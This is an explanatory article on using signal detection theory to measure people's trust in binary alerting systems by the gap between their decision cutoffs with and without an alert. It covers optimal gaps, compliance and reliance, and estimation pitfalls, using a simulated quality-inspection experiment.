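# Measuring trust in an alerting system by how far people shift their decision cutoff

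## Decisions made with the help of an alarm

An alerting system classifies each case it examines as "signal" or "noise" and shows the result to a person, who decides what to do. Examples include cockpit warnings and software that marks suspicious spots on medical scans. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, pointed to automated factories, airliner flight decks and power plant control rooms as places where a person works alongside such a system.

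A person responding to an alarm usually has some evidence of their own, such as a gauge reading, an image, or the appearance of an object. They can therefore adjust how much evidence they need before acting, requiring less when the alarm sounds and more when it stays silent. Since about 2001, researchers on human-machine interaction have used the size of that shift as a behavioural measure of trust in the system. The measure comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty.

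In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had students act as quality inspectors in a simulated factory. Each part appeared on the screen as a rectangle. Defective parts were longer on average than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped, so many parts could have been either. A small square above the rectangle was red if an alerting system had classified the part as defective and green if intact. The student then clicked "Accept" or "Reject" and learned at once whether the answer was right.

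Four parts in ten were defective. Participants gained one point for a right answer, lost one for rejecting an intact part, and lost two for accepting a defective part. The rectangle appeared in a different position each time, which made it hard to cheat by marking a length on the screen with a finger.

In the theory, the defective part is the signal and the intact part is the noise. "Signal" means the event a person is supposed to detect, even if it is unwelcome.

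### Ability and caution

Without the light, the inspector has only a part's length to judge by. If the inspector measured thousands of intact parts and plotted their lengths, the plot would form a bell curve. Defective parts would form a second bell curve further to the right, overlapping the first. The distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), is the inspector's sensitivity, written d'. At d' = 0 the curves coincide and length is useless as evidence. Douer and Meyer gave some students a hard task, with a d' of 1, and others a fairly easy one, with a d' of 2.3.

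Because the curves overlap, the inspector needs a rule for the doubtful lengths. The simplest is to reject every part longer than some cutoff and accept every shorter one. The cutoff, written c, is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, again in standard deviations. A positive c means that the inspector needs stronger evidence than a length at the midpoint gives before calling a part defective, and a negative c means that weaker evidence is enough.

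Two rates describe how the rule performs. The hit rate is the share of defective parts that the inspector rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of intact parts that the inspector rejects. Accepting a defective part is called a miss, and accepting an intact one is called a "correct rejection", even though the inspector does not press "Reject". With d' = 1 and the cutoff at the midpoint, the hit rate is 69% and the false alarm rate is 31%. Moving the cutoff up from the midpoint by one standard deviation lowers them to 31% and 7%, and moving it down by the same amount raises them to 93% and 69%. The inspector distinguishes defective from intact parts equally well in all three cases, and any shift in the cutoff that raises the hit rate also raises the false alarm rate.

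This is why the share of correct answers is a poor guide to ability. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives an example about remembering faces that carries over directly to parts. Suppose half the parts are defective. One inspector rejects 84% of the defective parts and 16% of the intact ones, and so is right 84% of the time. A colleague rejects 98% of the defective parts but also 50% of the intact ones, and is right only 74% of the time. The colleague looks like the worse judge. To check, convert each rate into a z-score, the number of standard deviations that corresponds to that share of a bell curve, and apply two formulas:

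d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

For the first inspector, the z-scores are about 1 and −1, so d' = 2 and c = 0. For the colleague, they are about 2 and 0, so d' = 2 and c = −1. The two inspectors tell good parts from bad equally well and differ only in how readily they reject parts. The percentage of correct answers had combined the ability to tell parts apart with the readiness to reject them.

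Both formulas assume bell curves of equal width, and Wixted notes that real data often depart from this. In the inspection task, the researchers at least control the lengths on the screen, though the student's perception adds some noise.

Theorists often describe the same cutoff on a different scale, using the response criterion, β (beta). This is how many times likelier a length at the cutoff is among defective parts than among intact ones. When the two curves have equal width, ln(β) = c × d'. At the midpoint β is 1, because that length is equally likely among defective and intact parts. One standard deviation above the midpoint, β is about 2.7 for an inspector with a d' of 1 and about 10 for an inspector with a d' of 2.3. The same c can therefore reflect a mild or a severe demand for evidence, depending on how well the person can tell defective parts from intact ones, which makes it risky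 to compare cutoffs between people of different ability.

### How often the light is right

The system is also a detector, with its own sensitivity and cutoff. Douer and Meyer used two systems. The better one had a d' of 2.3 and showed red for 87% of defective parts and 13% of intact ones. The weaker one had a d' of 1, with rates of 69% and 31%.

An inspector who sees a red light, however, wants to know the probability that the part is defective, which is called the positive predictive value (PPV). The negative predictive value (NPV) is the probability that a part is intact when the light is green. Both values depend on how common defects are as well as on the device. The table applies the better system's hit and false alarm rates to 10,000 parts. The top row uses the experiment's share of defects, and the other two use lower shares.

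| Defective parts in 10,000 | Red lights on defective parts | Red lights on intact parts | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3,480 | 780 | 82% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 870 | 1,170 | 43% | 98% |
| 100 | 87 | 1,287 | 6% | 99.8% |

The device is the same in every row. When defects are rare, false alarms on 13% of the many intact parts far outnumber the real detections, and in the bottom row about fifteen of every sixteen red lights are false. An inspector who gives little weight to a red light there has understood the situation well. The green light is almost always correct in that row, mostly because nearly every part is intact.

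Many working alarms resemble the lower rows more than the top one. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, attribute this to the "fail-safe approach" common in safety-critical industries, in which designers set the alarm threshold very low to miss as few dangerous events as possible. As a result, most of the alarms are false.

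### One cutoff for each light

For an inspector with a d' of 1, a part whose length lies one standard deviation above the midpoint has a 64% chance of being defective when there is no light. That chance rises above 90% if the better system shows red and falls to about 21% if it shows green, assuming that the system's mistakes are independent of the inspector's. The part's length is the same in all three cases, but a sensible inspector would reject it with a red light or no light and accept it with a green light.

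Robinson and Sorkin built a model of the aided user on this idea in 1985. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes the model as a sequence in which the system first gives its classification, "signal" or "noise". The person then examines the evidence as they would have without the system, but uses a low cutoff after "signal" and a high one after "noise". The alert changes only how much evidence they need before deciding that a signal is present.

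Robinson and Sorkin called this the contingent criterion model. The term used here, "contingent-cutoff strategy," means the same thing and matches the report's other vocabulary. In 2017, Bartlett and McCarley described it as the standard account of how people use a yes-or-no aid.

The cutoff gap is a person's cutoff without an alert minus their cutoff with one. In the inspection task, the green light counts as "no alert". Suppose a student rejects any part longer than a cutoff that is 0.5 standard deviations above the midpoint under a green light and 0.8 below it under a red light. The gap is then 0.5 − (−0.8) = 1.3. A student who ignores the light has a gap of zero. The right size for the gap depends on the two predictive values and the student's own sensitivity.

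### Trust, compliance and reliance

Everything so far concerns what people do, but trust is usually defined as an attitude. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as the user's sense that a device or a person will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. It borrows a framework from social psychology in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour, though other factors can intervene along the way. For example, an operator may trust a device and intend to use it but not have time.

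Someone may also think little of a system and still have to depend on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of research on AI-assisted decisions. The literature they survey separates "perceived" trust, which researchers measure by asking people, from "demonstrated" trust, which they infer from what people do. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, by Everett, Claessens and colleagues, also distinguishes trustworthiness from both trust and trusting behaviour. In the inspector's case, the predictive values in the table bear on the light's trustworthiness, the inspector's opinion of the light is trust, and the inspector's clicks are behaviour.

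People respond to a warning system in two ways, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting on an alert, as when the inspector rejects a part because the light is red. Reliance is refraining from action when there is no alert, as when the inspector lets a part through because the light is green. Joachim Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) suggested that the two might be dimensions of users' trust in the system, and Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) treated them as forms of response. Lee and See use "reliance" more loosely, for any dependence on automation, but the narrow sense is the one that matters for cutoffs.

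Both responses can be calculated from cutoffs if the person's cutoff without the system is also known. Wiczorek and Meyer measured this baseline in a very similar task, in which people sorted bars by length, first alone and then with a red or green cue. They computed compliance as the baseline minus the cutoff under red, and reliance as the cutoff under green minus the baseline. If the student with cutoffs of 0.5 and −0.8 has a baseline of 0, compliance is 0.8 and reliance is 0.5. The two always add up to the cutoff gap, so one cannot tell from the gap alone whether someone responds mainly to the red light or mainly to the green one.

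According to Douer and Meyer, a person who uses the same cutoff whatever the light shows is ignoring the system and has no trust in it. Someone who uses different cutoffs is taking the system's output into account, and "the larger the difference between the cutoffs, the greater the trust".

The cutoff gap is an attractive measure of trust because it requires no questionnaire and varies by degree. Earlier researchers had mostly asked people to rate their trust or counted how often they used the automation. Counting works badly for a light that is always on, since nobody has to switch to it. In theory, the gap is also unaffected by general caution, because an inspector who dreads shipping a bad part can lower both cutoffs by the same amount without changing the gap.

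The difficulty is in inferring attitude from behaviour. Lee and See list Meyer's 2001 paper among the works that define trust as a behavioural result, and they object to defining trust as behaviour because workload, awareness of the situation and self-confidence also influence behaviour. Self-confidence is a particular problem in the inspection task. A student who thinks the light is excellent but their own eye is even better may keep the two cutoffs close together, which under the proposal would mean they hardly trust the light.

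## How far the cutoff should move

Signal detection theory gives an exact size for the gap between the red-light and green-light cutoffs, as long as the inspector wants the highest average score and knows how accurate the system is. The calculation finds the best cutoff without a light, adjusts it for a red light and for a green one, and takes the difference between the two adjusted cutoffs. People's actual gaps may differ from this one, but can be compared with it.

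### The best cutoff without a light

In the inspection task, a right answer scores 2 points more than a wrong one on an intact part and 3 points more on a defective part. Rejecting a part therefore gives the higher expected score whenever the chance of a defect is above 40%.

The share of defective parts is also 40%, so an inspector who answered without looking would lose 0.2 points per part on average, whichever button they pressed. Even slight evidence from the length is then enough to decide the answer, and the best rule is to reject any length that is more likely among defective parts than among intact ones. This rule corresponds to a response criterion of β = 1, with the cutoff at the midpoint.

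With other payoffs or another share of defects, the best criterion is different. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a defect after the inspector has seen the length: they are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio of that length. The inspector should reject once those odds pass the break-even point, which happens at

β = [(1 − P) / P] × U

Here P is the probability of a signal before the inspector looks, and U is the points at stake on a noise case divided by the points at stake on a signal case. In the inspection task, the criterion β is (0.6 / 0.4) × (2 / 3) = 1. The cutoff is c = ln(β) / d'_H, where d'_H is the human's sensitivity.

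Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, apply the same two formulas to people with mood and anxiety disorders. They note that the base rate and the payoffs have additive effects on the best cutoff. In the inspection task, these effects cancel out because the scarcity of defects raises ln(β) by 0.41 and the heavier penalty for missing one lowers it by the same amount.

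### Adding the light

The light changes only P. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues show why in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* by comparing the expected value of each answer once the user has seen the cue. After an alert, the positive predictive value replaces the base rate as the probability of a signal. When there is no alert, that probability is one minus the negative predictive value.

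Take an inspector with a d' of 1 who works with the better system, whose d' is 2.3. To one decimal place, that system shows red for 87.5% of defective parts and 12.5% of intact ones. (The rounded rates of 87% and 13% would make the gap slightly too small.) Among 10,000 parts, 4,000 of them defective, the inspector would see:

- **Red lights** on 3,500 defective parts and 750 intact ones. The odds against a defect are 750 / 3,500, or 0.214. Multiplying by the payoff ratio of 2/3 gives β = 1/7. Since d'_H is 1, the cutoff is ln(1/7) = −1.95.
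- **Green lights** on 500 defective parts and 5,250 intact ones. The odds against a defect are 10.5, so β = 7 and the cutoff is ln(7) = 1.95.

The optimal gap is 1.95 − (−1.95) = 3.9.

These cutoffs are extreme. The curve for intact parts peaks half a standard deviation below the midpoint, so the cutoff under a red light is almost one and a half standard deviations below the length of a typical intact part. Under a red light, the ideal inspector rejects about 93% of the intact parts and 99% of the defective ones. Under a green light, they accept about 93% of the defective parts. They disagree with the light on about 156 parts in 10,000, or less than one part in a block of fifty.

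The best inspector almost always follows the light instead of their own judgment of length. A red light multiplies the odds of a defect by 7, while for someone with a d' of 1, each standard deviation of length changes the odds by a factor of only 2.7. It takes nearly two standard deviations of length to outweigh the light, and lengths that extreme are rare.

### Why the share of defects drops out of the gap

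Let h be the system's hit rate and f its false alarm rate. A red light multiplies the odds of a signal by h / f, and a green light multiplies them by (1 − h) / (1 − f). The two criteria are therefore

β under red = [(1 − P) / P] × U × f / h

β under green = [(1 − P) / P] × U × (1 − f) / (1 − h)

The base rate and the payoffs appear in the same way in both lines. Subtracting one logarithm from the other removes them, and dividing by the human's sensitivity gives the gap between the cutoffs:

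optimal gap = ln[h(1 − f) / ((1 − h)f)] / d'_H

In medical testing, the fraction inside the logarithm is called the diagnostic odds ratio. *Measures for concordance and discordance with applications in disease control and prevention* also expresses it as the odds that a positive result is right multiplied by the odds that a negative result is right, and notes that it does not depend on how common the disease is. For the better system, the ratio is 49. With 4,000 defective parts in 10,000, the odds that a red light is right are 4.67 and the odds that a green light is right are 10.5. With 100 defective parts, the odds are about 0.07 and 693. Both pairs multiply to 49, so as defects become rarer, the odds that a red light is right fall by the same factor as the odds that a green light is right rise.

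The base rate and the payoffs still determine where the two cutoffs sit. If only one part in a hundred is defective and everything else stays the same, the best cutoff without a light is 4.19, because defects are so rare that the inspector needs very strong evidence to reject a part. A red light lowers the cutoff to 2.24 and a green light raises it to 6.14. The gap is still 3.9, but this inspector accepts nearly everything. Even under a red light they reject only about 4% of the defective parts, because the chance of a defect is still under 7%, far below the 40% at which rejecting becomes the better choice. The optimal gap can therefore be the same for someone who almost always follows the light and someone who almost never acts on it.

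Changing the payoffs also shifts both cutoffs by the same amount. If 40% of parts were defective but accepting a defective one meant losing 10 points, the cutoffs would be −3.24 under red and 0.65 under green, again 3.9 apart.

The system's threshold does affect the gap, but it affects the division between compliance and reliance more. In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) work through a case in which the user and the system both have a d' of 1 and a false alarm costs half as much as a miss. The system's cutoff is 0.3 standard deviations below the midpoint, so it gives alerts fairly readily. The user's best cutoff is −0.693 without the system, −1.321 after an alert and 0.313 when there is no alert. The alert therefore moves the cutoff by 0.63, and the absence of one moves it by 1.01. A system that seldom misses a signal warrants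 more reliance than compliance. An ideal user of the "fail-safe" alarms common in industry would show an even larger imbalance in the same direction.

### Four pairings of person and system

With the signal rate and payoffs Douer and Meyer used, the ideal cutoffs are symmetrical around the midpoint in all four pairings of their two tasks with their two systems.

| Inspector's d' | System's d' | Cutoff under red | Cutoff under green | Optimal gap |
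|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2.3 | −1.95 | 1.95 | 3.9 |
| 2.3 | 1 | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | −0.85 | 0.85 | 1.7 |

The optimal gap is larger for the better system than for the weaker one, as one would expect of a measure of trust. But the gap for the better system also falls from 3.9 to 1.7 when the inspector has the sharper eye. The light is just as informative as before, and a red light still multiplies the odds of a defect by 7. But for an inspector with a d' of 2.3, one standard deviation of length changes the odds by a factor of 10, so shifting the cutoff by 0.85 standard deviations is enough to match the effect of the light. In a proof in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) use the fact that the two cutoffs close in on the midpoint as the person's sensitivity grows, while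 the two criteria stay fixed.

Meyer and Kuchar write that the optimal difference between the cutoffs is independent of the user's sensitivity. That is true of ln(β), the scale on which they define the optimal shift, but not of c. In ln(β), the optimal shift is 3.9 for every user of the better system and 1.6 for every user of the weaker one. Locke and Robinson recommend ln(β) for comparing observers whose sensitivity differs, and the table shows why. Measured in c, two ideal users of the same system can have cutoff gaps of 3.9 and 1.7, even though both give the light the optimal weight.

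When the system's own cutoff is at the midpoint, the optimal gap is about 1.6 or 1.7 times the ratio of the system's d' to the person's, over the range of sensitivities in the table. The gap is therefore almost the same for all evenly matched pairs, at 1.6 when both are poor detectors and 1.7 when both are good ones.

### What the right gap achieves

An ideal user's decisions are better than those of either detector alone, though sometimes only just. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), which uses the ideal user as a benchmark for real ones, sets out how to compute the joint performance. The overall hit rate is an average of the person's hit rates under the two lights, weighted by how often signals produce each light:

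joint hit rate = h × (hit rate under red) + (1 − h) × (hit rate under green)

The joint false alarm rate has the same form, with f in place of h and the person's false alarm rates in place of their hit rates. The usual formula for d' then gives the joint sensitivity from the two joint rates. For the inspector with a d' of 1 and the better system, the joint hit rate is 87.8% and the joint false alarm rate is 12.2%, for a joint d' of 2.33. The system alone has a d' of 2.3, so the inspector adds only 0.03.

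Meyer and Kuchar looked for a shortcut. They computed the best joint sensitivity for many combinations of person and system, allowing the system's cutoff to vary until the result was as high as possible, and fitted a curve to the answers:

best joint d' ≈ √(d'_H² + d'_A² − 0.3 × d'_H × d'_A)

Here d'_A is the system's sensitivity. Without the last term, the formula would give the best result possible if the system passed on its full evidence. Subtracting that term accounts for what is lost when the system reduces the evidence to a red or green light. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.998 with the computed values.

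The formula gives a combined d' of 1.3 for two detectors with a d' of 1 each, and 3.0 for two with a d' of 2.3 each. When one has a d' of 1 and the other 2.3, it gives 2.37 whether the stronger detector is the person or the system. The exact answers are 2.33 when the system is stronger and 2.44 when the person is, because only the system's evidence loses detail. Douer and Meyer list 2.3 for both cases. They also print the formula with both sensitivities in the last term squared, which must be a slip. That version gives only about 1.5 for two detectors with a d' of 2.3, which is worse than either alone, while their own table lists 3.0.

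The gain is largest when the person and the system are about equally good. Meyer and Kuchar point out that when one is much better than the other, the better detector alone does nearly as well as the pair, and a badly chosen gap between the user's cutoffs can make the pair worse. They divide the user's actual shift in ln(β) by the optimal shift and treat the ratio as the degree of trust. A ratio of 1 means the user trusts the system as much as it warrants, a lower ratio means too little trust, and a higher ratio means too much.

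Whether it is worse to move the cutoff too little or too far depends on the inspector and the system. If the inspector with a d' of 1 moves only half as far as they should with the better system, the joint d' falls to 2.10, and the factory would do better to let the system decide alone. (Douer and Meyer's participants in this pairing did something close to that.) If the same inspector moves twice as far as they should, they follow the light almost every time and reach 2.30, so excessive trust hardly hurts their performance. For a skilled inspector with the weaker system, moving too far does more harm. Moving half the proper distance lowers the joint d' only from 2.44 to 2.40, but an inspector who treats the weaker system as if it were the better one, and uses a gap of 1.7 instead of 0.7, drops to 2.22, below the 2.3 they could have reached with no system.

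### What the calculation assumes

Meyer and Kuchar state nearly the same assumptions as Douer and Meyer. Some are there for convenience, but the optimal gap depends directly on others. When those fail, a person can depart from the optimal gap for reasons unrelated to trust.

- **The evidence follows two bell curves of equal width.** This is what lets a single division by d'_H convert ln(β) into a cutoff.
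- **The light leaves the curves alone.** A red light may change how much evidence the inspector demands, but not how well they see. Meyer and Kuchar themselves cite an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto in which people may have discriminated differently when there was an alert, perhaps because they examined the situation more carefully.
- **The user and the system make independent errors, given the true state.** The light and the length will agree more often than chance across all parts, because both carry information about defects. The assumption is that among defective parts alone, or intact parts alone, knowing the light would not help anyone guess the length. Douer and Meyer suggest that this may hold when the two detectors examine different properties of an object, such as its optical and its electromagnetic signature. Meyer and Kuchar expect the information to overlap in many real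 settings, which reduces what the system can add.
- **The payoffs are the same under both lights.** If a supervisor punished people more harshly for missing a defect after a red light than after a green one, U would differ between the two criteria and would no longer cancel. The points must also capture what the user cares about.
- **Cases are independent over time.** A run of defective parts does not make the next part more likely to be defective.
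- **The user knows how good the system is.** The ideal inspector needs the system's hit and false alarm rates together with the base rate, or else the two predictive values, and must also know their own sensitivity.

The last assumption is hard to meet, since the predictive values change whenever the base rate does. Botzer and colleagues gave groups of people different information and asked them to set the threshold of a warning cue in a simulated quality control task. No group found the best setting, but those who saw the predictive values came closest.

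## How the shift is estimated from a person's answers

Researchers who control the task and the system, and know the person's sensitivity, can calculate the optimal gap in advance. They have to infer the person's actual cutoffs from the answers, because few inspectors could name the length at which they switch from "Accept" to "Reject", and the computer records only which button they press.

### From clicks to cutoffs

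Researchers first sort a person's trials by the colour of the light. For each colour, they compute a hit rate and a false alarm rate, then calculate the cutoff as for an unaided inspector, as minus half the sum of the z-scores of the two rates. The shift is the cutoff under green minus the cutoff under red.

Suppose an inspector judges 500 parts, 200 of them defective, with the help of the better system:

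| Light | Defective parts rejected | Intact parts rejected | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 162 of 174 | 27 of 39 | 0.93 | 0.69 | −1 |
| Green | 8 of 26 | 18 of 261 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 1 |

Under red, the z-scores of the two rates are about 1.5 and 0.5, which gives a cutoff of −1. Under green, they are about −0.5 and −1.5, which gives a cutoff of 1, so the gap is 2. Douer and Meyer report these average cutoffs for people with a d' of 1 who used this system. The optimal gap for these people is 3.9.

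The answers are sorted by the light's colour first because pooling them hides the shift. Over all 500 parts, this inspector rejects 85% of the defective parts and 15% of the intact ones, which gives a cutoff of 0 and a d' of 2.1. The cutoff is 0 because the cutoffs for the two colours cancel out. The d' is higher than the inspector's own sensitivity, which is 1 within each colour, because it includes the help from the light.

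The sign can also cause confusion. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c. Without it, this inspector's gap would be −2.

### What to compare the cutoffs with

This inspector's gap of 2 could be all compliance, if their cutoff without the light is 1, or all reliance, if it is −1. To separate compliance from reliance, we need to measure this third, unaided cutoff as a baseline.

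Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, took this approach from research on doctors. Vashitz, Meyer and colleagues (2009), in *Defining and measuring physicians' responses to clinical reminders*, had analysed data from a large computerised reminder system for patients with cardiovascular disease. They found evidence that doctors complied with reminders, but no evidence that they relied on the absence of one. Wiczorek and colleagues applied the idea to cutoffs. Students in their study looked for the digit 3 in a blurred grid of nine digits, with a red or green cue in some blocks and no cue in others.

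A baseline also helps in comparing systems. Suppose people use a cutoff of −0.5 after an alert from either of two systems. If their baseline is also −0.5, they are ignoring both alerts. If it is 0.5, they are complying with both, shifting their cutoff by a full standard deviation. Without the baseline, we would know only that the two systems had the same effect.

The baseline cutoff is also an estimate. For someone with a d' of 1, forty unaided trials, half of them signals, give a cutoff with a standard error of about 0.2. If the baseline estimate is 0.2 too high, compliance looks 0.2 larger than it is and reliance 0.2 smaller. Such errors can make the two responses look more different than they are, but they don't change the gap between the cutoff when the system gives an alert and the cutoff when it is silent.

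Douer and Meyer had no unaided blocks. They propose assessing compliance and reliance by how far each cutoff lies from zero and from its optimal value. Zero is a reasonable stand-in for the baseline in their task because an ideal unaided inspector would put the cutoff there, but real inspectors may not. An inspector who is afraid of passing a defective part might use a cutoff of −0.5 whatever the light shows. Measured from zero, this person has a compliance of 0.5 and a reliance of −0.5, despite ignoring the light. Where defects are rare, even an ideal inspector's unaided cutoff is far from zero.

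Comparing a person's cutoffs with the optimal ones shows whether the person gives the light the right weight. The cutoffs of the inspector in the table fall 0.95 short of the optimum under each colour. But a person can be close to the optimum without using the light at all. For an inspector with a d' of 2.3 and the weaker system, the optimal cutoffs are −0.35 and 0.35, so someone who ignores the light and keeps a single cutoff at the midpoint is only 0.35 away from each.

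### When someone always follows the light

An inspector who always follows the light rejects every part under red, so the hit rate and the false alarm rate are both 1. No finite z-score corresponds to a rate of 1, because the tails of a bell curve never end. The formula therefore gives a cutoff of minus infinity under red. Under green, where both rates are 0, it gives plus infinity. These values describe the behaviour reasonably well, since no length would change the inspector's answer. But researchers cannot average an infinite cutoff with other people's cutoffs, so they adjust the rates.

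The log-linear correction, a common adjustment, adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of trials before computing each rate. In Douer and Meyer's scored block of 50 parts, the better system shows red for about 17 defective parts and 4 intact ones. A full follower, who rejects all of these, has corrected rates of 17.5/18 and 4.5/5 and a cutoff of about −1.6. Over 500 parts, with 174 defective and 39 intact parts under red, the same behaviour gives a cutoff of −2.5.

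The choice of correction also matters. The 1/(2N) rule changes only extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind the rate. Rhodes, Cowan and colleagues (2018), in *Interaction effects on common measures of sensitivity*, instead moved extreme rates by 0.01, which they call the simplest and perhaps most common approach. Brown and White, in *The optimal correction for estimating extreme discriminability*, recommend adding a constant between 0.25 and 0.5 to every response count when running more trials is impossible. Adding 0.5 to every count is the log-linear correction. The table applies these rules to an inspector who always follows the better system.

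| Correction | Gap from 50 parts | Gap from 500 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(2N) rule | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Add 0.5 to every count (log-linear) | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Add 0.25 to every count | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Move extreme rates by 0.01 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The optimal gap for an inspector with a d' of 1 is 3.9. The same behaviour could look like too little trust, almost exactly the right amount, or too much, depending on the correction and the number of parts.

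With the log-linear correction and 50 parts, 3.2 is also the largest gap anyone can get, so even an ideal inspector would fall short of 3.9. They would average about 2.9, because they would occasionally overrule the light. An inspector whose true gap is 2 would average about 1.9, so the correction shrinks large gaps much more than moderate ones. Douer and Meyer do not state how they handled extreme rates. If they used this correction on single blocks, it could account for only about half of the distance between the observed gap of 2 and the optimum of 3.9.

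A ceiling like this can also distort comparisons between groups. Rhodes and colleagues simulated two groups of people in two conditions, where the effects of group and condition added together without interacting. When performance was close to perfect in the best group and condition, standard tests often found an interaction anyway, because the ceiling compressed the better group's scores. Adding more participants made this false result more common. Their simulations were about d', but a ceiling can distort the gap in the same way. If it limits the measured gap with a good system but not with a poor one, people will seem to distinguish the two systems less than they really do.

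*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values* (Hautus, 1995) compared the log-linear correction with the 1/(2N) rule in simulated experiments of 20 to 400 trials. The log-linear correction was usually less biased, and it always underestimated d', whereas the 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction. Both did worse with fewer trials and with more extreme cutoffs. With 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average d' of only 0.56 for an observer whose true d' was 1 and who answered "signal" on 95% of noise trials, much as someone who trusts a red light would.

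Hautus also suggests avoiding corrections by asking for graded answers, such as "certainly defective" or "probably defective". These produce several pairs of hit and false alarm rates, which are rarely all extreme. This helps more with estimating d' than with estimating the gap. If an inspector never accepts a part under red, the ratings can be used to locate the boundary between "certainly" and "probably" defective, but not the boundary between rejecting and accepting.

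### When a cell is almost empty

Each cutoff estimate uses two groups of trials, or cells, one of signals and one of noise. A better system leaves fewer trials in the cells where it is wrong. In a block of 50 parts, the better system shows green for only about three defective parts, so the hit rate under green can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. For the inspector with a true gap of 2, the standard error of the gap is roughly 0.6 from 50 parts and 0.2 from 500. Averaging over many people reduces this random error but not the bias from the corrections.

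In a second experiment, Douer and Meyer used a system that missed only 0.4% of defective parts. With 20 defective parts in a block, fewer than one block in twelve would have any defective parts under a green light, so most people have no hit rate under green. The log-linear correction still gives them a rate of 50%, because it counts half a rejection out of one trial, but that figure contains no information about the person. This system shows green for about 10 intact parts per block. An inspector who accepts all of them gets a corrected cutoff of about 0.85, which is the highest possible value but far below the optimal cutoff of 4.6.

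Pooling several people's answers is one possible remedy, but Stanislaw and Todorov advise it only for people with similar sensitivity and similar cutoffs. For example, if two inspectors each have a d' of 1, but one has a cutoff of −2 under red and the other has a cutoff of 0, their average cutoff is −1. Their pooled rates, however, give a cutoff of −0.66 and a d' of only 0.7. Pooling would not help in the second experiment anyway, because its 30 participants judged a total of 600 defective parts in their scored blocks with this system, and only two or three of those parts would have come with a green light.

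A multilevel model pools people's data partially. It estimates everyone's cutoffs together and pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, most strongly when that person has little data. The tutorial *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* shows how to fit signal detection models as multilevel regressions, with a measure of uncertainty for each estimate. If a cell is empty for everyone, though, the result depends on the model's assumptions.

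### Fitting a curve to the lengths

Hit and false alarm rates throw away some of the evidence. In the inspection task, the computer knows the exact length of every part, but the rates record only whether it was defective. A researcher can instead plot how often the inspector rejects parts of each length, separately for red and green, and fit an S-shaped curve to each set of answers:

probability of rejecting = Φ[(length − cutoff) / s]

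Φ is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of the value in brackets, and s describes how inconsistent the inspector is. The cutoff is the length at which the inspector rejects half of the parts. If the inspector demands less evidence under red, the red curve lies to the left of the green one, and the gap is the distance between them.

*Generalization Mediates Sensitivity to Complex Odor Features in the Honeybee* also treats a sideways shift of the fitted curve as bias and the slope as sensitivity. It first corrects for guessing, since inattention can distort both. The same correction makes sense for an inspector who sometimes clicks without looking.

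Curve fitting works better for cells with few parts because it uses every part, whether defective or intact. With the alarm-prone system, ten intact parts under green can still help locate the cutoff if the inspector accepts the short ones and rejects the long ones. If the inspector accepts all ten, the cutoff probably lies above the longest of them, and the fit gives only a lower limit. That is still less misleading than a number created by a correction.

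The method needs a task in which one recorded quantity measures the evidence. Length does this for the rectangles, but no single number describes how strongly a blurred grid of digits appears to contain a 3. The curve's scale also differs slightly from that of the usual formula, which uses hit and false alarm rates. The curve gives the cutoff in standard deviations of the actual lengths, while those rates also reflect the inspector's imprecise perception. If perceptual noise has half the spread of the lengths, a cutoff of 1 on the curve corresponds to about 0.9 by the usual formula.

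### Planning the experiment

The number of trials an experiment needs depends largely on its smallest cell. To show an inspector 20 defective parts under a green light from the better system, researchers need about 400 parts if 40% are defective, and about 16,000 if 1% are. Researchers therefore tend to make signals common in laboratory tasks. In the study by Wiczorek and colleagues, half of the trials contained the target. But when 95% of alerts were correct, a block of 100 trials would still contain only two or three false alarms from the system.

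People also need practice before their answers count, with feedback after every trial, so that they can learn how accurate the system is and how well they judge the parts themselves. Their cutoffs may drift while they learn, and computing one pair of rates from a drifting cutoff causes the same distortion as pooling answers from two different inspectors. Douer and Meyer told participants that the first 50 parts with each system were mainly for learning and that only the next 50 would count towards their assessment. They reasoned that this was enough practice for such a simple task and that a short scored block would prevent fatigue, but the short block also left few answers in each cell.

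To separate compliance from reliance, the same people must also work without the system, and the timing of these unaided blocks matters. Wiczorek and colleagues put 40 unaided trials before each of two aided blocks of 100. Between the two unaided blocks, the average d' rose from about 0.9 to 1.3. If they had used only the first unaided block as a baseline, they would have compared people's practised performance with their unpractised performance, and counted any change in caution that came with practice as a response to the alerts.

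## People shift their cutoff less than they should

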